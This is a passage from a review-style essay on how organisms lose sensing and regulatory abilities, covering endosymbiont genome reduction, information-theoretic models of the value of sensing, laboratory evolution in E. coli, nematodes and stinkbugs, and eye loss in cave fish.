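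On the narrow count, *Buchnera* has about as many switches as its small genome would suggest, so the loss of switches seems less like a separate effect of being kept. A switch has no use once the genes it controls are gone. Brinza and colleagues found that *Buchnera* has only 9% of the pathways *E. coli* uses to break down food, and *E. coli* regulates 83% of the genes in such pathways, compared with 40% of the genes for building molecules. *Buchnera* therefore lost the part of its metabolism that needed the most regulation. However, most bacteria with so few genes live inside hosts, so the curve cannot show how many switches a free-living bacterium of that size would need. *Scaling of Protein Function across the Tree of Life* (2023) says biologists still have no settled explanation for the near-square rule.

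As genomes shrink, bacteria also lose some kinds of gene switch sooner than others. Galán-Vásquez, Sánchez-Osorio and Martínez-Antonio (2016), in *Transcription Factors Exhibit Differential Conservation in Bacteria with Reduced Genomes*, compared *E. coli* with 113 related bacteria that have smaller genomes. Switches that only turn genes on tended to disappear first, followed by those that only turn genes off. Switches that can do both lasted longest, and many of these also help to pack the DNA. The researchers knew of no endosymbiont with a genome smaller than about 170,000 bases that had any of these switches. They used similar genes in *E. coli* to infer which switches control which genes in each bacterium, so they could have missed a protein that had taken on a new role.

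### A sensor that stays on

One of the sensors in *Sodalis* still does part of its original job, so it reveals more than a missing gene would about how a bacterium loses the ability to sense something. In *Attenuation of the Sensing Capabilities of PhoQ*, Pontes, Smith and colleagues (2011) studied this sensor, a protein in the cell membrane that responds to magnesium. In *Salmonella*, low magnesium is a sign that the bacterium is inside a host cell. PhoQ then activates a partner called PhoP, which turns on genes that alter the outer membrane and protect the bacterium from antimicrobial peptides, small molecules that animals use to kill bacteria. When magnesium is plentiful, PhoQ turns the response off.

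*Sodalis* still needs PhoP. Disabling it made the bacteria about 1,000 times more sensitive to antimicrobial peptides. A week after tsetse flies were injected with bacteria, a comparison strain with working PhoP was present in 26 of 32 flies, but the strain without PhoP was present in none of 32.

The *Sodalis* sensor, PhoQ, hardly responds any more. A thousandfold change in magnesium changed the activity of one protective gene only about twofold, and adding antimicrobial peptides had no significant effect. In *Salmonella* that lacked its own PhoQ, the *Sodalis* version could still activate PhoP but barely responded to magnesium. *Sodalis* still has a PhoP binding site in front of a broken gene for importing magnesium, so an ancestor probably used PhoQ to sense magnesium.

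Pontes and colleagues offer three explanations. The bacterium may have had less reason to sense magnesium once its magnesium importer had broken. It may also have had no need to turn the protective genes off once it lived permanently inside the fly. Or losing the ability to sense magnesium may have helped. The fly's body fluid contains both plenty of magnesium and antimicrobial peptides, so a working sensor would turn off the defences just when the bacterium needs them.

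The last explanation is that *Sodalis* lost its magnesium sense mainly because the host is constantly dangerous, rather than because living there is easy. Similarly, the jellyfish does better to swim all the time when there is always a predator nearby. We cannot tell from the experiments which of the three explanations is right, and PhoQ may now respond to a signal that nobody has tested.

Pontes, Babst and colleagues (2008) found in *Quorum Sensing Primes the Oxidative Stress Response in the Insect Endosymbiont* that *Sodalis* can also still sense the density of its own population, and that it uses this ability to turn on genes that protect it from reactive forms of oxygen.

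A comparison with other endosymbionts suggests what may happen to PhoQ next. The table uses figures that Pontes and colleagues collected in 2011.

| Endosymbiont | Genome (millions of bases) | Age of partnership (millions of years) | PhoP and PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sodalis glossinidius* | 4.17 | Unknown, probably recent | Both present |
| *Serratia symbiotica* | 2.57 | Unknown | PhoP present, PhoQ cut short |
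| *Wigglesworthia* | 0.69 | 40–80 | Both absent |
| *Blochmannia* | 0.70–0.79 | 50 | Both absent |
| *Carsonella* | 0.16 | 120 | Both absent |
| *Buchnera* | 0.42–0.65 | 150 | Both absent |

In *Sodalis*, two of the protective genes are already permanently active without PhoP. If the others became permanently active too, the bacterium could lose both PhoP and PhoQ and keep its defences. The table also shows that age alone does not determine genome size, since *Carsonella* has a much smaller genome than *Buchnera* even though its partnership with its insect host is younger.

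### Responding to the host's needs

An endosymbiont that makes amino acids for its host could still need to sense changes in the host's demand for them. Aphids live on plant sap, and *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid* (2011) describes how the amount of leucine, an amino acid, in wheat sap varies over the day. *Buchnera* might save energy by making less leucine when the aphid is getting plenty from the sap.

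The evidence that *Buchnera* changes its gene activity in response to its host is mixed. Brinza and colleagues review experiments in which researchers gave aphids too much or too little of particular amino acids, and *Buchnera* usually changed its gene activity only slightly. In one experiment, the genes for making leucine became more active a day after the aphids' food ran short of it, and less active when there was too much. The response was no longer significant after seven days, so an experiment that measured only then would have missed it. Researchers have also found larger differences in gene activity between *Buchnera* in embryos and in mothers, which suggests that the bacterium can change its gene activity more than the diet experiments imply.

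The methionine switch *metR* is intact in only one of the five *Buchnera* strains. Brinza and colleagues cite a proposal that this strain's aphid gets unusually variable amounts of a raw material for methionine from its food. If so, the strain may have kept the switch because its supply remained unpredictable, even though it depended on its host as completely as the other strains did. One gene in one strain is weak evidence, but it fits Lankester's claim about uniform conditions better than his claim about easy living.

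Reed beetles provide stronger evidence. Their larvae live underwater on root sap, which has few amino acids, while the adults eat leaves. Their endosymbionts have about 410 protein-coding genes and only four or five switches. *Symbionts with eroded genomes adjust gene expression* (Carvalho, Wingert and colleagues, 2025) compared the bacteria's gene activity in larvae and adults of four species. In every species, genes for making amino acids were more active in the larvae's bacteria. In one, these made up 16 of the 28 genes that were more active in larvae. The endosymbionts of two species also make pectinase, an enzyme that breaks down plant cell walls. In one of those two, the pectinase gene was clearly more active in adults.

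In these bacteria, some regulation has survived along with the retained task, and it follows changes in what the host needs. Carvalho and colleagues have not yet shown which switches are responsible, and the host may cause some of the changes by controlling the supply of raw materials. The endosymbionts also responded to a month of cold by making more of the proteins that help other proteins fold, but this result comes from only two cold samples and three warm ones. None of these responses shows that the bacteria anticipate anything, so they are evidence about the bacteria's ability to sense changes, not about whether they have a model of their environment.

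### The smallest genomes

Planthoppers, another group of sap-sucking insects, have carried the endosymbionts *Sulcia* and *Vidania* for about 263 million years. For *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (2026), Michalik, Franco and colleagues sequenced DNA from 149 planthopper species and found *Vidania* in 87 of them. They compared complete genomes and estimated that the ancestral *Vidania* had at least 169 genes, 43 of them for making seven amino acids. They found many later gene losses and no apparent gains.

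Two *Vidania* genomes, with 50,141 and 52,460 bases, are the smallest known in any bacterium. (Mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of our cells, descend from bacteria and have even smaller genomes, but biologists no longer class them as bacteria.) The two *Vidania* come from distantly related planthoppers. Each genome shrank independently from one about three times as large in an ancestor, yet they ended up with very similar genes. Both have lost the pathways for six amino acids and kept all the *Vidania* genes for making the seventh, phenylalanine.

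Both lineages kept the pathway for making phenylalanine, which insects convert to tyrosine to harden and darken their outer covering. If chance alone had decided which pathway survived, the two lineages would probably have kept different ones. This is good evidence that genes can survive extreme genome reduction when the bacteria still perform a task that depends on them.

However, only a small share of the surviving genes help make phenylalanine, which *Vidania* still has to do itself. About 55 of the genes in these genomes copy DNA, build proteins or do other basic work in the cell, and even this set is incomplete. *E. coli* uses more than 30 genes to copy its DNA, while *Vidania* strains have between two and eight of them. *Vidania* therefore no longer does everything necessary to keep itself alive, and the host probably supplies some of the missing proteins.

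Other microbes can also take over some of the work of making amino acids. The two planthoppers with the smallest *Vidania* genomes have both lost *Sulcia*, which makes other amino acids. Michalik and colleagues found a bacterium called *Tokpelaia* in one of them and a *Sphingomonas* in the other, each with nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids. *Vidania* may have lost its other pathways because these newcomers did the same work. In other planthoppers, though, the researchers found no replacement for many of the genes that *Vidania* has lost. The insects' diet may have changed instead, since the young of two of the affected families eat fungi.

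The planthopper *Meenoplus skotinophilus* lives in caves. Its *Vidania* has a larger genome, of 84,795 bases, but is the only one in the study that has lost the phenylalanine pathway. It can still make lysine. Insects use both amino acids in their outer covering, and Michalik and colleagues suspect that a cave insect has less need of a hard, dark one. They have not tested this, and their samples might have missed a microbe elsewhere in the insect that supplies phenylalanine. If they are right, the bacterium lost its most persistent pathway because its host's life had changed, although the host still kept the bacterium.

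Hosts do not keep endosymbionts indefinitely. All the planthoppers in the study that had lost both *Sulcia* and *Vidania* instead carried fungi from a group that has repeatedly replaced old endosymbionts. Moran told Sridhar that a decaying endosymbiont may limit the temperatures its host can survive, because the endosymbiont's proteins become unstable. Some gene losses therefore seem to make a bacterium worse at the task the insect keeps it for.

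### Drift or economy

Bacteria might also lose genes because a smaller genome saves material and energy. *Buchnera* fits this explanation poorly, because each cell contains many copies of its genome, and a cell under strong pressure to save DNA could start by making fewer copies. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (2015) describes Muller's ratchet as one of the most widely accepted explanations for genome reduction in bacteria that live in hosts, but adds that biologists are far from establishing the mechanisms.

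Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues looked for the effects of drift in five groups of insect endosymbionts. For each gene, they divided the rate of protein-changing mutations by the rate of silent ones, then divided the endosymbionts' ratio by the ratio in free-living relatives. A result above 1 means weaker constraint in the endosymbiont. For the typical gene, the result was 5.8 in *Buchnera* and between 1.7 and 6.4 in the other groups, as expected if selection had become less effective.

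But some genes scored below 1, meaning selection conserved them more strongly in endosymbionts than in free-living bacteria. Drift alone would not produce this. Among the genes that remained strongly conserved in several groups, seven help to make amino acids, which may be part of the retained task. At least 35 have no direct connection with the host, and many of these help to build or fold proteins. One of the folding proteins, GroEL, can mask the effects of harmful mutations. A bacterium with many damaged proteins may depend on GroEL more than a healthy one, so decay in some genes can make others more important.

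*Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* reports a similar pattern in relatives of *Sodalis* that live in lice. In 297 genes that all of them had kept, selection against protein changes appeared stronger in the lineages with smaller genomes. Timing may explain part of this, because a recently separated lineage still carries harmful mutations that selection has not had time to remove.

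Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues also tested drift without a host. They repeatedly put two lines of *E. coli* through tight population bottlenecks for at least 5,500 generations. The bacteria lost DNA and accumulated mutations in many genes for transporters and receptors, which interact with the environment. About four-fifths of the protein changes replaced an amino acid with a chemically different one, which is often harmful. In larger *E. coli* populations that evolved for 561 generations, only one of the 12 protein changes that spread throughout a population was of this kind. Laboratory workers fed all these bacteria, so feeding alone cannot explain the difference, but the experiments differed greatly in length as well as in population size.

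Living in a host does not always shrink a bacterium's genome. *The earthworm—Verminephrobacter symbiosis* contrasts bacteria that live in stinkbugs with bacteria that live in gutless marine worms. Both kinds live outside their host's cells. The stinkbug bacteria occupy closed pockets of the gut and have reduced genomes like those of *Buchnera*, while the worm bacteria have genomes as large as those of their free-living relatives. Isolation from other bacteria may explain the difference, because bacteria that can still exchange genes can escape the ratchet. The worms may also expose their bacteria to more varied conditions as they move through the seabed.

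The evidence that selection shrinks genomes to save resources is stronger for bacteria that live without a host. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most common organisms in the ocean, has only about 1.3 million bases and some 1,350 genes. It lives in water with very little food, where a smaller genome saves scarce nitrogen and phosphorus. Unlike the genome of *Sodalis*, its genome has very short gaps between genes and hardly any pseudogenes. *Pelagibacter* also still makes nearly all its own amino acids. Biologists call this kind of reduction streamlining.

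Streamlining requires selection that can act on very small savings, which in turn requires a large effective population. Even in the ocean, the effective population is much smaller than the number of cells. ENIGMA, a research programme at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculated that a well-mixed population of a trillion bacteria, with a typical amount of gene exchange, would have an effective size below ten million. That could still be large enough for selection to favour a saving of one part in a million, but the same saving would have practically no influence in an endosymbiont with an effective population of a few hundred.

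*Polynucleobacter*, a freshwater bacterium, seems to have undergone both kinds of reduction. Some strains live freely in lakes and ponds, while others live only inside *Euplotes*, a single-celled ciliate that cannot survive without the bacteria. One free-living strain has a genome of about 2.2 million bases, less than half the size of *E. coli*'s, with few pseudogenes. A closely related endosymbiont has about 1.6 million bases and many pseudogenes. Their common ancestor probably already had a small genome with few pseudogenes, and the strain that moved into a host then lost more genes, leaving many behind as pseudogenes. Someone who studied only the endosymbiont might attribute all of its missing genes to life inside a host, although its free-living ancestors had probably already lost many of them.

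## Loss of sensing in laboratory lines, 2000 to 2026

No one observed *Buchnera* move into aphids, so biologists have to infer from its genome whether drift, steady conditions or a reliable food supply removed its sensors. In the laboratory, the researchers are the keepers and know what conditions they provided. They can often keep the ancestor frozen, and they can add a single mutation to it to test its effect. They can also vary the conditions while continuing to feed the organisms, which separates the effect of steady conditions from that of a reliable food supply. The two usually occur together in nature.

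### When a sense pays for itself

A sense is useful only if it reduces an organism's uncertainty about something that matters. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) calculated how much such information can be worth. Their model applies to a hypothetical annual plant that can grow in a form suited to wet years or a form suited to dry years, and that leaves four seeds in the right form and none in the wrong one.

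If all the plants in a lineage took the wet form, the lineage would die out in the first dry year. When wet and dry years are equally common, the lineage grows fastest in the long run if half of its plants take each form. Half of them then die every year and the rest leave four seeds each, so the lineage doubles. If the plants could foresee the weather, none would die and the lineage would quadruple. Foresight therefore adds one doubling, or 1 bit, per generation.

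Now suppose that 99% of years are wet. Without foresight, the lineage does best if 99% of its plants take the wet form, and over many years it multiplies by an average of 3.78 per generation. With foresight it would multiply by 4, which is only 5.8% more, or 0.081 bits. If the more common condition has probability p, perfect foresight is worth

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per generation. This is the entropy of the environment, a standard measure of uncertainty. It does not depend on the number of seeds, because that number affects growth equally with and without foresight.

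| Share of years with the more common condition | Value of perfect foresight (bits per generation) | Share of offspring worth giving up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 28% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 5.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Selection should preserve a sense if it adds more to growth than it takes away. A sense that reduces a plant's seed production by 10% is well worth having if half the years are dry, but not if only 1% are. The gain and loss are equal when about 2% of years are dry.

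*The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* simulates a similar trade-off in phages, viruses that infect bacteria. In the simulation, a strain that adjusted to its surroundings beat one that always behaved the same way when both released 15 new viruses from each cell they destroyed. When the researchers lowered the adjustable strain's output to represent the burden of gathering information, it started to lose at between 12 and 13 viruses per cell.

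Real senses are imperfect. If a cue is the same for all the plants, its value equals its mutual information with the weather (the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the weather). *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* places growth with such a cue between growth with no information and growth with perfect foresight. If wet and dry years are equally common, a forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.28 bits. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) found that each increase in information adds less to growth than the one before. An organism may therefore benefit from keeping a crude sense in conditions where a more precise one would not be worth maintaining.

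Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) proved in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* that a cue can be worth more if each individual senses it separately. When all the plants share one forecast, a mistake affects the whole lineage, so some plants should ignore the forecast as insurance. If each plant makes its own forecast and 80% are right every year, the lineage grows by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2, a gain of 0.68 bits. Separate forecasts still cannot be worth more than perfect foresight, which is worth 1 bit.

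The entropy is an upper limit on the value of a sense, and the actual value is often lower. The simple model assumes that all the plants face the same weather, that each year's weather is independent of the last, and that a plant in the wrong form leaves no seeds. If a plant in the wrong form instead leaves half as many seeds as one in the right form, perfect foresight is worth 0.42 bits when wet and dry years are equally common, and only 0.01 bits when 99% of years are wet.

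The most an organism can gain from sensing depends on how varied and unpredictable its conditions are, not on who supplies its food. A wild organism in a hot spring whose temperature never changes gains nothing from sensing temperature. Laboratory bacteria that are fed every day but kept at randomly changing temperatures still have plenty to sense.

However, a keeper can make a sense less valuable by making mistakes less harmful. If wet and dry years are equally common, but a gardener rescues plants that take the wrong form so that they leave 99% as many seeds as the others, foresight is worth only 0.007 bits. Lankester's easy-living claim could be right in such a case, even though the weather varies as much as before. Providing food alone would not make mistakes harmless enough, because a well-fed animal that misjudges a predator still gets eaten.

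### A false association in *E. coli*

The clearest laboratory example of an organism losing a model of its environment is the *E. coli* that stopped treating heat as a sign of low oxygen. The researchers who reported the experiment in 2008 started from the idea that a network of genes and proteins might predict changes in its surroundings, much as a nervous system does.

The researchers first tested this in a computer simulation. Simulated cells needed a protein to collect food, but making it took a lot of energy, so they did best if they made it only when food was about to arrive. Two signals gave information about the food. In one especially difficult environment, food arrived shortly after either signal appeared alone, but not after both appeared together. The cells started with random networks, and in one run they evolved to follow this rule. Only 11 of the 31 links in the best cell's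 network were essential. Cells that anticipated food well evolved in all nine kinds of environment the researchers tried, though not in every run.

Living *E. coli* encounters a simpler pattern. Its surroundings warm to 37°C as soon as it enters a mammal's mouth, but oxygen runs low only later, in the gut. A cell that responds to the warmth can therefore start changing its metabolism before oxygen becomes scarce.

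When the researchers warmed cultures from 25°C to 37°C and kept oxygen plentiful, the bacteria still turned down genes for using oxygen. Across the genome, the response to warmth correlated at 0.39 with the response to a fall in oxygen. The correlation was only 0.11 for salt or sugar stress and close to zero for ultraviolet light, so this was not just a general response to stress. A fall in oxygen also turned on genes that protect against heat.

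The link between warming and preparing for low oxygen might have been a fixed consequence of the cell's chemistry. To test this, the researchers kept a population under conditions that reversed the natural order. Oxygen rose from zero to its normal level 40 minutes after each rise in temperature, and fell to zero 40 minutes after each drop in temperature. Preparing for low oxygen when warmed was now always the wrong response. In fewer than 100 generations, the population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than 50%. The evolved bacteria had their greatest advantage over their ancestors just after oxygen rose.

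The association had weakened. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the two responses was 0.53 in the ancestor and 0.19 in the evolved strain. After 44 minutes, it was 0.39 and 0.06, respectively. Under the new schedule, warmth reliably came before plenty of oxygen, but a correlation near zero suggests that the bacteria had mostly dropped the old association and had not yet replaced it with the opposite one.

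The old association was harmful in the new conditions, so selection against it was much stronger than if the bacteria had merely stopped using it. The researchers evolved only one population, and they could not be certain that the original association came from life in the gut. But the experiment shows that bacteria can very quickly lose a link between two events once one no longer predicts the other, even though both events still matter to them.

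### Worms that ignore crowding

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. Its larvae can sense crowding from pheromones, chemicals that other worms release. When there is too much pheromone, a larva enters the dauer stage, in which it can survive for a long time but cannot reproduce. This is useful if crowding means that food will soon run out. In a dense laboratory culture that regularly receives fresh food, however, pheromone is always abundant but food does not run out, so worms that keep growing leave more offspring than those that become dauers.

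*Parallel evolution of domesticated Caenorhabditis species targets pheromone receptor genes* (2011) found that two strains of *C. elegans* grown at high density had independently become resistant to certain pheromones. In both strains, a deletion had removed the same two neighbouring genes, *srg-36* and *srg-37*. Each gene encodes a receptor for the same pheromone, and either receptor is enough to detect it, so a worm must lose both genes to lose this way of sensing it. A related species, *C. briggsae*, had also become resistant in dense cultures, partly because it had lost a similar gene.

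The repetition is good evidence that these losses were advantageous. *C. elegans* has about 20,000 genes, so if the loss made no difference, random mutations would be very unlikely to disable the same pair in two separate lines within a few decades. The worms also lost only part of their sense of smell. *Selection on a Subunit of the NURF Chromatin Remodeler* (Large, Xu and colleagues, 2016) reports that one of these strains, LSJ2, accumulated only 188 new mutations in about 50 years in the laboratory. *C. elegans* has more than 1,000 genes for chemical receptors, so the great majority must have survived unchanged.

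LSJ2 and N2, the standard laboratory strain, both descend from one worm that researchers isolated in 1951. A laboratory in California split their ancestors into separate cultures in 1957 or 1958. N2 then lived for about 15 years on plates of jelly covered with bacteria, and LSJ2 for about 50 years in a liquid made from soya and beef liver. When Large and colleagues exposed larvae of both strains to pheromone extract, N2 readily entered the dauer stage but LSJ2 did not.

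People maintained both strains, so maintenance alone poorly explains why only LSJ2 stopped responding to crowding. LSJ2 spent much longer in the laboratory, which could account for some of the difference, but a competition experiment shows that the conditions matter too. LSJ2 has lost 60 letters of DNA from another gene, *nurf-1*, which affects growth, egg-laying and the response to some pheromones. Large and colleagues put this deletion into worms that otherwise resembled N2, then grew them with worms that had the intact gene, both in the liquid and on plates. People supplied the food in both experiments. The deletion gave its carriers an advantage of about 4% in the liquid but a disadvantage of about 8% on plates, where their share of the population fell from half to a quarter in six weeks.

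N2 also changed in the laboratory, though in other ways. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* reports that changes in two genes led N2 to prefer high oxygen and low carbon dioxide while feeding. The worms still respond to these gases, but differently from wild worms. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* adds that N2 gathers in groups less readily than wild worms and produces more offspring. It attributes these changes to short generations, plentiful food and simple surroundings, conditions that researchers created without intending to select for anything.

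Selection can act on worms' pheromone receptors without a keeper. According to Northwestern University's *catching evolution in the act* (2019), natural selection acts in wild worms on the same smell genes that had changed in laboratory worms. In the laboratory, a keeper's feeding contributed to the loss because crowding no longer led to hunger, but the receptors were harmful because they responded to a danger that no longer existed.

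### Turning *E. coli* into an insect's partner

The brown-winged green stinkbug, *Plautia stali*, depends on bacteria in a special part of its gut. Mothers smear the bacteria on their eggs, and the young swallow them after hatching. Researchers can sterilise the eggs and give the young a different bacterium, which lets them study the start of a partnership like the one between aphids and *Buchnera*.

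In *Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist* (2022), Koga, Moriyama and colleagues gave the young insects *E. coli*. Only 5–10% survived to adulthood, compared with more than 70% of those with their natural bacteria and none of those without bacteria. They then let the *E. coli* evolve in the insects. To speed this up, they used a strain that mutated about 100 times as fast as usual because it could not repair certain copying errors. In each generation they chose either the first insect to mature or the greenest one (healthy adults of this species are green) and fed its gut bacteria to the next batch of young.

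In one line, many more insects began to survive in the second generation, and in another, this happened in the seventh. The bacteria in both lines also grew more slowly, had smaller cells and could no longer swim. One line had a mutation in *crp*, the gene for CRP, which helps *E. coli* turn on its lactose genes when glucose is missing. The other had a mutation in *cyaA*, a gene needed to make the signalling molecule that activates CRP. Either mutation therefore disrupts the cell's response to running out of glucose, which normally changes the activity of about 470 genes. When the researchers put each mutation separately into ordinary *E. coli*, it made the bacteria much better partners for the insects.

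Koga and colleagues suggested that bacteria packed tightly in the insect's gut are always short of food, so they keep turning on genes for using other sugars even when none are present, which would waste energy. Later experiments, reported in *Disruption of methionine synthesis repressor makes Escherichia coli mutualistic to host stinkbug* (Wang, Koga and colleagues, 2026), gave a more specific explanation of why the insects benefit. The mutation in *cyaA* turns down *tnaA*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid tryptophan and produces a toxic by-product. With less of the enzyme, the insect has more tryptophan and less of the toxin.

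The bacteria may therefore have lost the response because losing it made them better at a task the experimenters were selecting for, rather than because it had become useless. A partnership does not require this loss, since the stinkbug's natural bacterium still has all the genes for the glucose response, although it has hundreds of pseudogenes.

Wang and colleagues tested another switch, MetJ, by deleting its gene. When *E. coli* has plenty of methionine, MetJ turns down the genes for making more. Without MetJ, the bacteria kept making it, and more of their insect hosts reached adulthood. A cell living alone would benefit from stopping production when it has enough, but an insect that needs methionine would benefit if the cell continued. The deletion did not improve the insects' colour, body size or egg production, and combining it with the loss of *tnaA* gave no further benefit. Wang and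 colleagues engineered this mutation, so the result shows how losing a switch could help a new partnership, but not that bacteria usually lose this one.

A bacterium can spread well inside insects without being good for them. For *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* (2026), Cai, Moriyama and colleagues gave young stinkbugs equal mixtures of *E. coli* and a natural bacterial partner. The table compares insects that carried only one kind of bacterium. Its last column shows which bacterium won when each *E. coli* strain competed with the insect's main natural partner.

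| Bacterium | Insects reaching adulthood | Eggs per female in 30 days | Winner against the main natural partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main natural partner | 72% | About 300 | (not applicable) |
| Evolved *E. coli* | 57% | Under 100 | Usually the *E. coli* |
| *E. coli* with only the *cyaA* mutation | 56% | Under 100 | The natural partner |
| Ordinary *E. coli* | 4% | Under 100 | The natural partner |

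The evolved strain also displaced four other natural partners, which came from stinkbugs on islands in south-western Japan. It had accumulated 40 mutations. The *cyaA* mutation alone was not enough to displace the main natural partner, so some of the other mutations must have helped the strain compete.

Cai and colleagues describe the evolved strain as a potential cheater, because it can replace a better partner while reducing the number of eggs the insect lays. They point out that the original experiment selected bacteria for the survival and colour of their hosts, but not for egg production, which hardly improved. The evolved strain might spread less easily in the wild, where the natural partner is already on the eggshell when the young hatch. In the laboratory, the insects drank both kinds of bacteria in equal numbers.

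### Why unused abilities decay

Crowded worms did better without their pheromone receptors, and the stinkbug experimenters selected *E. coli* for traits that the lost responses had suppressed. It is harder to tell why an ability decays when it has merely become useless. The longest-running test comes from 12 populations of *E. coli* that Richard Lenski founded from a single ancestor in 1988. Every day, laboratory workers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid in which glucose is the main food, so the bacteria have little or no use for their ability to digest many other foods.

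In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported on the first 20,000 generations. They tested the bacteria on many different foods, using a dye that changes colour as cells respire, and found that all 12 populations had lost some of their ability to use them. Some populations had evolved high mutation rates. If random mutations had mainly caused the losses, these populations should have lost more than the others, but Cooper and Lenski found no significant difference. Most of the losses also happened early, when helpful mutations were spreading fastest. They concluded that the losses were mostly side effects of mutations that helped the bacteria grow on glucose.

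In 2014, Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx came to a different conclusion about bacteria that had evolved for 50,000 generations. They measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food, whereas the earlier tests had measured how much a dye changed colour. They found far fewer declines than those tests had suggested, and a surprising number of improvements. The populations with high mutation rates now had significantly more declines, which suggests that most of the decay came from random mutations accumulating. Some of the growth these populations had lost returned at a lower temperature. Leiby and Marx took this as a sign that mutations had made the bacteria's enzymes less stable, since warmth makes an unstable protein more likely to fall apart.

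Growth rate is the better measure of whether a bacterium can still live on a food, so Leiby and Marx have stronger evidence about how much the populations lost overall. But selection still mattered in at least one case. In 2001, Cooper, Lenski and colleagues showed that all 12 populations had lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. The genes for using ribose lie beside a mobile element that often causes deletions, so about one cell in 20,000 lost the ability each generation. At that rate, mutation alone would have removed it from only about 10% of cells in 2,000 generations. Cells without the genes also grew 1–2% better on glucose, which explains why the losses spread through all the populations so quickly.

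After 50,000 generations of daily feeding, the bacteria in these lines could still grow on many foods they had hardly encountered in the laboratory. This shows how much an organism can retain while its keepers maintain it, although digestion is not a form of sensing.

Evolving computer programs provide another test, because researchers can inspect every mutation. In the software system Avida, programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time, which they can gain by performing logical operations on numbers. In 2007, Elizabeth Ostrowski, Charles Ofria and Lenski moved programs that could do several operations to an environment that rewarded only one. Many lineages lost unrewarded operations. Selection contributed to these losses as well as chance, because some mutations that destroyed an unused operation were helpful in the new environment.

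The programs depended completely on people for hardware and electricity throughout. They evolved and kept several abilities while those abilities earned a reward, and began to lose them when the reward stopped.

### Flies in the dark

In 1954 Syuiti Mori, a biologist at Kyoto University, began keeping a line of fruit flies in permanent darkness. The flies still had eyes in 2012, after about 1,400 generations.

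The neutral rate estimated earlier for an eye with 100 genes of its own is about one lasting loss every 10,000 generations, which gives only about a 13% chance of any such loss in the flies' 1,400 generations. Losing their eyes might save the flies some energy, but even helpful mutations take time to arise and spread. Useless organs can therefore last for decades in the laboratory, so the fact that the flies still have eyes doesn't show that they need them.

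The flies from the dark line have also kept something closer to an environmental model, an internal clock that lets fruit flies anticipate dawn and dusk. Michio Imafuku and Takashi Haramura reported in 2011 that these flies still had a daily rhythm of activity after about 1,300 generations without a sunrise. Selection may have preserved the clock because it also coordinates processes inside the body, or its genes may not have had enough time to decay. In contrast, the *E. coli* in the reversed environment lost most of their association between heat and low oxygen in fewer than 100 generations, because the association caused the same mistake in every cycle.

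## Eye loss in cave fish, 2004 to 2026

Mori's flies still had eyes after 1,400 generations in the dark. Some fish have lived in caves for much longer, and many have lost their eyes. Biologists have learned most about this from the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a small freshwater fish. In the rivers of Mexico and Texas it has large eyes and ordinary colouring, but at least 30 caves in north-eastern Mexico contain pale, blind populations of the same species. Estimates of the age of these populations range from about 20,000 years to a few million.

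Surface fish and cave fish can still interbreed, so geneticists can cross them to find which stretches of DNA make the eyes small. The surface fish also show roughly what the cave fish's ancestors were like. Researchers use the tetra to test neutral decay, the modern version of Darwin's explanation by disuse, against two alternatives. Losing the eyes may have saved energy, or it may have been a side effect of an improvement elsewhere in the body.

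### How the eye forms and dies

A cave fish embryo starts to grow eyes. *Evolution and Development in the Cavefish Astyanax* (Jeffery, 2009) describes how a lens forms, with a cup of tissue behind it that would normally become the retina, the light-sensitive layer. Both are slightly smaller than in a surface fish. Lens cells then begin to die, and retinal cells begin to die a few days later. The retina keeps producing new cells, but they die before becoming part of it. The eye therefore stops growing while the rest of the fish gets bigger, and skin eventually covers the eye.

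In 2000, Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and William Jeffery swapped lenses between cave fish and surface fish embryos that were about a day old. They operated on only one side of the head, so the other eye served as a comparison. A cave fish that received a surface fish's lens grew a large eye on that side, with a cornea, an iris and light-sensing cells. A cave fish's lens placed in a surface fish died when it would have in a cave fish, and the eye around it degenerated. Cave fish therefore still have most of what they need to build an eye. They may lack something they need to use it, because cave fish with restored eyes did not respond to light in a 2003 experiment.

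The biologist Misty Riddle suggests in Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes* that starting an eye and then destroying it may be the least disruptive way to lose one, because the eye's early development is so closely tied to the brain's.

### Bigger jaws, smaller eyes

Jeffery and his colleagues traced the death of the lens to hedgehog proteins, signals that help determine what each part of an embryo becomes. In cave fish embryos, a wider band of cells along the middle produces these proteins than in surface fish. In 2004, Yamamoto, Jeffery and a colleague raised hedgehog activity on one side of surface fish embryos, which suppressed the eye on that side.

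Hedgehog also helps to form jaws, which are larger in cave fish, and taste buds, which are more numerous. In 2009, Yamamoto, Jeffery and colleagues reported that changing early hedgehog activity affected these traits too. In one test they gave a surface fish an extra hedgehog gene that responded to heat, and its eyes and taste buds changed with the temperature. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, call this the most direct evidence that one gene affects both. Selection may therefore have favoured fish that fed better in the dark, and damaged their eyes as a by-product. But Culver and colleagues add that the natural difference in hedgehog activity between cave and surface fish may be too small to have these effects.

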